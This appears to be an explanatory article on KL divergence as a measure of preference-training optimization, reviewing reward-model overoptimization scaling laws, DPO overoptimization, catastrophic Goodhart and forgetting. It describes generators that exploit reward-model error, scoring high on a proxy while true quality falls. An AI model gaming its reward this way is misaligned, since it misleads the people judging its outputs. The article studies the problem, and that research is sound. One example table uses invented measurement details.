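Comparing the selected output with a single output from the base model removes the problem. Best-of-four from a generator that has learned nothing beats the base model's output 80% of the time. If the generator has learned to reproduce best-of-four perfectly, the win rate rises to 94%, the same as for best-of-16 from the base model.

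### What to report

The entries on the right describe the generator with a divergence of 15 nats, using invented measurement details. The standard errors come from the variation between prompts, because several outputs for one prompt are little evidence of how the generator behaves on others.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Base model | Supervised checkpoint before any training on winners; training also started from it |
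| Prompts | 500 requests not used in training |
| Sampling | Temperature 1.0 for both models, no tokens excluded, at most 1,024 tokens |
| KL divergence | KL(π ‖ base) = 15.0 nats per output, standard error 0.3 |
| Estimator | k1, summed over tokens, eight outputs per prompt |
| Selector and judge | The reward model used in training; human judgments reported separately |
| Win rate against the base model | 80.0%, standard error 0.8 points, ties counted as half |
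| Equivalent n by win rate | 4.0, with a 95% interval from 3.6 to 4.4 |
| KL of the quantile distribution | 0.64 nats, calculated separately for 30 prompts with 300 outputs from each model |
| Divergence at equal quantile | About 14.4 nats, by subtraction |

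## Does divergence from the base model track absorbed selection?

The KL divergence from the base model predicts a generator's quality well as long as the training method stays the same. It can't be used to compare different methods, because reinforcement learning moves a model much farther from the base model than best-of-n does for the same gain in quality. A large divergence may have almost any cause, so the measure only sets an upper limit on how much selection a generator can have absorbed.

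### A reward model in the place of people

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured overoptimization, in which the selector's scores keep rising while true quality falls. Collecting human judgments at every level of optimization would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model compared pairs of replies and always preferred the one it scored higher. They then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons.

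The base model in most experiments was a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 that had already learned from human demonstrations. Gao and colleagues optimized its replies against a proxy, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning, and recorded the gold model's score. They set the base model's average gold score to zero and scaled the scores to a standard deviation of one. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fit the results:

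best-of-n: gold score = d · (α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d · (α − β·ln d)

The coefficients α and β come from the data and differ between methods and between proxies.

For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), where the curve's slope, α − 2βd, is zero and the score is α²/(4β). The score returns to the base model's level at twice that d, or four times the KL divergence. For example, if the peak came at best-of-32, with a divergence of 2.5 nats, then best-of-60,000, at 10 nats, would be no better than a single draw. The curve for reinforcement learning falls more slowly after its peak and returns to the base model's level at about 7.4 times the peak's divergence.

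Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve after seeing results up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then drew up to 60,000 replies per prompt, and the curve still held at 10 nats, which is a stronger test than fitting data they already had. The curve for reinforcement learning is less secure because its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it can't be right very close to the base model.

Within each method, the results were regular enough to use for planning. The coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, and larger proxies had a smaller β, so quality fell later. A 6-billion-parameter base model gained less from optimization than the smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

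The two coefficients roughly correspond to two kinds of error. Random error in the proxy makes the gold score rise more slowly but cannot by itself make it fall. The earlier reward model, whose scores correlated at 0.7 with true quality, is an example. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to replies unlike those the proxy was trained on, where its scores no longer track the gold model's.

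One of their sample prompts is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a proxy of 12 million parameters, best-of-10 picked "A sponge". Best-of-100 picked a reply about a tornado, which had a higher proxy score than the sponge (0.90 against 0.23) but a lower gold score (−0.34 against 0.48). Best-of-30,000 picked a reply about potholes, and its gold score of 0.55 was higher than the sponge's, though most people would surely prefer the sponge. The experiment measures how far a proxy departs from the gold model. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't capture the gold model's own departures from human judgment.

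### Why reinforcement learning moves farther

Both the improvement in the gold score and its decline took far more KL divergence with reinforcement learning than with best-of-n. The divergence of best-of-n grows only with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each step changes the model that the previous step produced, and without a KL penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

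When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning at first had a lower gold score at the same proxy score, but later reached a higher peak. They concluded that KL divergence should not be used to compare the amount of optimization between different algorithms, and gave two reasons.

Some changes, such as a new opening phrase, raise the divergence without affecting either score. In the chain-rule decomposition, they contribute to the divergence among outputs of equal rank. A method that makes many such changes will look heavily optimized by this measure when it isn't.

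Conversely, a small, targeted change can matter a great deal. Suppose a generator behaves like its base model except on one request in 1,000, where it always gives a reply that the base model would give one time in a million. Its divergence on that request is 13.8 nats, but the average over all requests is only 0.014 nats. A developer who looked only at the average would think the models were practically identical.

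### Does a KL penalty help?

Gao and colleagues varied the strength of the penalty on divergence and found that the gold score depended only on the divergence the model had reached. A stronger penalty made training level off earlier on the same curve, much as stopping it early would have done. The penalty did not seem to steer training toward changes that the reward better justified.

The penalty raised the proxy's score at a given divergence but produced no measurable gain in gold score. Many comparisons, including the one between J-BOND and REINFORCE, plot reward-model score against KL divergence, and a method that does better on such a plot may not produce better outputs.

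Gao and colleagues warn that the result could be especially sensitive to training settings. Their algorithm, proximal policy optimization, already discourages large changes from one step to the next, and they could not explain why this seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty. Shah and colleagues' experiments showed that where the penalty enters the calculation also matters.

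Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, put the penalty in the reward and trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarize Reddit posts. Training the 2.8-billion-parameter model with the penalty was stable and effective. Runs that rewarded randomness in the outputs instead of closeness to the base model overoptimized even at a twentieth of the learning rate. So a penalty can determine whether training succeeds in practice. This is consistent with Gao and colleagues, because a penalty that works like early stopping would also prevent a collapse.

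Çağatan and Akgün also conclude that the divergence a model can safely use varies with its size, whereas the two base models in the 2022 experiment peaked at nearly the same point. They ran each configuration only once, so some of the variation may be chance.

Fresh human judgments change the relationship again. Gao and colleagues calculated what would happen if a developer trained a new reward model k times along the way, assuming that the coefficients stayed the same and that the distances d added up from round to round. The final gold score would be

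d · (α − β·ln d + β·ln k),

which is β·d·ln k higher than with a single reward model at the same total distance. They did not test this prediction. Repeated best-of-n breaks the second assumption, since its divergence, rather than the square root of it, grows roughly in proportion to the number of rounds. If the prediction is even roughly right for reinforcement learning, two models equally far from their base could differ in quality because one developer consulted people more often.

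### Preference training without a reward model

DPO and similar methods overoptimize even though they have no separate proxy to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summaries, using DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven strengths of regularization. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased.

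With weak regularization, the win rate often peaked after a quarter of the training data and then declined while the divergence kept growing. IPO was less prone to this than the other two methods. The smallest model moved farthest from its base at the same settings, and its win rate started to decline almost at once.

Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fit these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d, which is essentially the best-of-n formula, fit them about as well as the reinforcement learning curve. The results therefore confirm the rise and fall, but they don't show that these methods behave more like reinforcement learning than like best-of-n.

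Rafailov and colleagues also tested how well a reply's length explains its log-ratio. Length explained more in smaller models and in models that had stayed closer to their base. They suggest that a model with little capacity, or little room to diverge from its base, learns the simplest feature first. A small divergence therefore does not show that a model has learned quality rather than length. In Gui and colleagues' experiment with BoNBoN, the estimated divergence likewise did not reveal that replies were much longer.

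### Tiny divergence, unlimited reward

For scores with a normal distribution, KL divergence does limit the gain in average score. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, give a short proof of the limit of √(2·KL) standard deviations that Mroueh's work also contains. It starts from a general inequality, which holds for any function f of the output:

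average of f under the new model ≤ KL(new ‖ base) + ln(average of e^f under the base model).

Take f to be t times the score's excess over the base model's average, where t is any positive number. If the scores are normal with standard deviation σ, dividing by t gives

gain ≤ KL/t + t·σ²/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2·KL)/σ, where it equals σ·√(2·KL).

The proof requires the base model's average of e^f to be finite. If the scores are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a high score falls more slowly than any exponential, that average is infinite for every t and the inequality gives no limit on the average score. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a generator can then have an arbitrarily high average score, however small the allowed divergence.

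The construction sets a high score threshold and raises the total probability of outputs above it to a small fixed value, without changing the relative probabilities of outputs on the same side of the threshold. If a base-model output scores above t with probability 1/t³ for every t above 1, the base model's average score is 1.5.

| Threshold | Base probability above it | New probability above it | New average score | KL(new ‖ base), nats |
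|---|---|---|---|---|
| One thousand | 1 in a billion | 1% | 16.5 | 0.151 |
| One million | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 0.1% | about 1,500 | 0.034 |
| One billion | 1 in 10²⁷ | 0.01% | about 150,000 | 0.005 |

Lower in the table, the score rises sharply, but the divergence shrinks because the generator produces the extreme outputs so rarely that their huge log-ratios hardly affect the average. If those scores are entirely reward model error, the generator's true quality is no better than the base model's. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", after the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

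The generator in the first row diverges less from the base model than best-of-two, which is at 0.19 nats, but it makes some outputs ten million times as likely. Best-of-n would need about ten million draws, and a divergence of 15 nats, to bring those outputs to 1%. Neither the decomposition by rank nor the win rate reveals this increase. The construction preserves the proportions among outputs with the same score, so the whole divergence falls in the term for rank, and the win rate is only about 50.5%.

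Current reward models may not have such heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 texts from Llama 7B-chat with an open reward model, Starling 7B-alpha, and the scores looked roughly normal. They also searched directly for token sequences with high scores. The best one had a log-probability of about −1,340, so producing it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats to the divergence, but only 0.026 to the average score. Their search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, so it doesn't rule out worse cases. The theorem implies that a KL penalty doesn't exclude the dangerous generators, but not that training would find them.

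Light-tailed errors alone do not make optimization safe. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty can raise true quality without bound if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit. Gao and colleagues nevertheless saw quality fall. Kwa and colleagues favor the explanation that the errors were not independent, because the features that fool a reward model may also make a reply worse.

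### Divergence as a predictor of forgetting

KL divergence may be better at predicting what a model loses on other tasks. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, either by fine-tuning on given answers or by reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. They measured how far its scores dropped on unrelated benchmarks. At equal performance on the new task, reinforcement learning caused much less forgetting.

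The divergence from the base model, measured on prompts from the new task, accounted for much of the difference. A quadratic function of this divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models. It explained 96% in a small image network that had learned to classify digits and clothing and was then trained further on digits alone, and the models from both training methods fell on the same curve. Measures of how much the network's weights had changed explained at most 58%.

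These figures use KL(base ‖ new). The direction usually used in preference training, KL(new ‖ base), did nearly as well in the image network, at 93%, but values from the two directions are not interchangeable.

In one experiment, which is close to expert iteration, the model sampled its own answers to science questions and learned only from the correct ones. At the same accuracy, it stayed much closer to its base and forgot less than a model fine-tuned on answers from other sources. Shenfeld and colleagues explain that, among all distributions whose outputs always pass a pass/fail test, the one obtained by filtering the model's own outputs has the smallest KL(new ‖ base). The source of the answers seems to matter more than the algorithm. In the image network, ordinary fine-tuning caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning when the training labels came from the always-correct distribution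 closest to the base.

Later tests found a weaker relationship. *Retaining by Doing* reports a correlation of 0.52 between divergence and forgetting across its models, methods and datasets, and some models with a larger divergence forgot less. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) trained language models on new documents and measured forgetting on instruction following and mathematics. For synthetic news articles, all four correlations were positive, between 0.22 and 0.54. For biomedical documents, three of the four were negative, the lowest being −0.55. Each of these correlations comes from only six models, and the 95% interval around −0.55 runs from about −0.94 to 0.47. That interval is too wide to show that the relationship reverses, but it fits poorly with a strong positive relationship.

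Part of the disagreement may come from where the divergence is measured. According to *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026), the rise in loss on an old task that the model had fully learned is exactly KL(old ‖ new) on that task's data. Shenfeld and colleagues measure the divergence on the new task instead, which is far more practical, since nobody can list everything a model used to do. But no theorem links the two measurements, and Shenfeld and colleagues leave open why divergence on the new task should be informative about the old ones. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) explicitly assumes this relationship and builds on it.

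Even a perfect predictor of forgetting would measure a cost of training, not the amount of selection the model has absorbed.

### What a divergence figure can certify

The best case for KL divergence is that it limits how far the probability of any event can move. Suppose the base model's replies have some property, such as containing medical advice, with probability p, and the new model's replies have it with probability q. Reducing every reply to a yes or no cannot increase the divergence, by the data processing inequality, so

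q·ln(q/p) + (1−q)·ln((1−q)/(1−p)) ≤ KL(new ‖ base).

The table shows the largest q that this allows, next to the most that best-of-n with the same divergence could achieve.

| KL, nats | Equals best-of- | 1% event, any training | 1% event, best-of-n | One-in-a-million event, any training | One-in-a-million event, best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 4 | 26% | 3.9% | 6% | 4 in a million |
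| 1.20 | 8 | 41% | 7.7% | 11% | 8 in a million |
| 3.17 | 64 | 80% | 47% | 27% | 64 in a million |

The divergence alone limits how probable an event can have become under the generator, but the limit is weak, especially for rare events. At 15 nats there is almost no limit, since any event with a base probability above one in 3.3 million could have become certain. A much tighter limit holds if the generator is known to be a faithful copy of best-of-n, but the divergence can't establish that.

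The limit on win rates is tighter. By Gui and colleagues' formula for the optimal model, a generator 0.1 nats from its base can win at most 63% of comparisons, whoever the judge is. Both limits also apply to averages over many prompts, but they then don't limit the result for any single prompt. Both require measuring the divergence from the original base model as KL(new ‖ base), using the same sampling settings for both models and allowing for sampling error.

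For the gain in average quality, the amount of preference data sets a second limit. Aouad and colleagues study a simplified model in which the true qualities of different responses are independent and normally distributed, and any response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. A developer with M comparisons can then gain at most

σ · √(2 · min{KL, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

With 90,000 comparisons and p = 1%, the second term is 7.5 nats. A generator cannot gain anything more from the data by moving farther than that from its base model. This calculation probably underestimates how much the generator can gain from the comparisons, because a real reward model also generalizes from one text to similar ones.

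They tested the predicted pattern with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard, proxies of up to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The pattern explained between 97% and 99% of the variation in the gains. The tests used best-of-n and exponential tilting, both of which change probabilities only according to the proxy's score. They therefore support divergence as a measure of optimization when nearly all of the divergence comes from optimizing that score. They don't address Gao and colleagues' objection about reinforcement learning.

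No limit of this kind identifies the selector. If there are no ties, a generator that perfectly copies best-of-eight for the longest reply and one that does the same for the shortest are both 1.20 nats from the base model. A reader who likes long replies prefers the first to the base model 89% of the time and the second 11%. A third generator, which has only learned to open every reply with a phrase that the base model uses 30% of the time, is also 1.20 nats away. If the phrase makes no difference to the reader, they prefer this generator to the base model 50% of the time.
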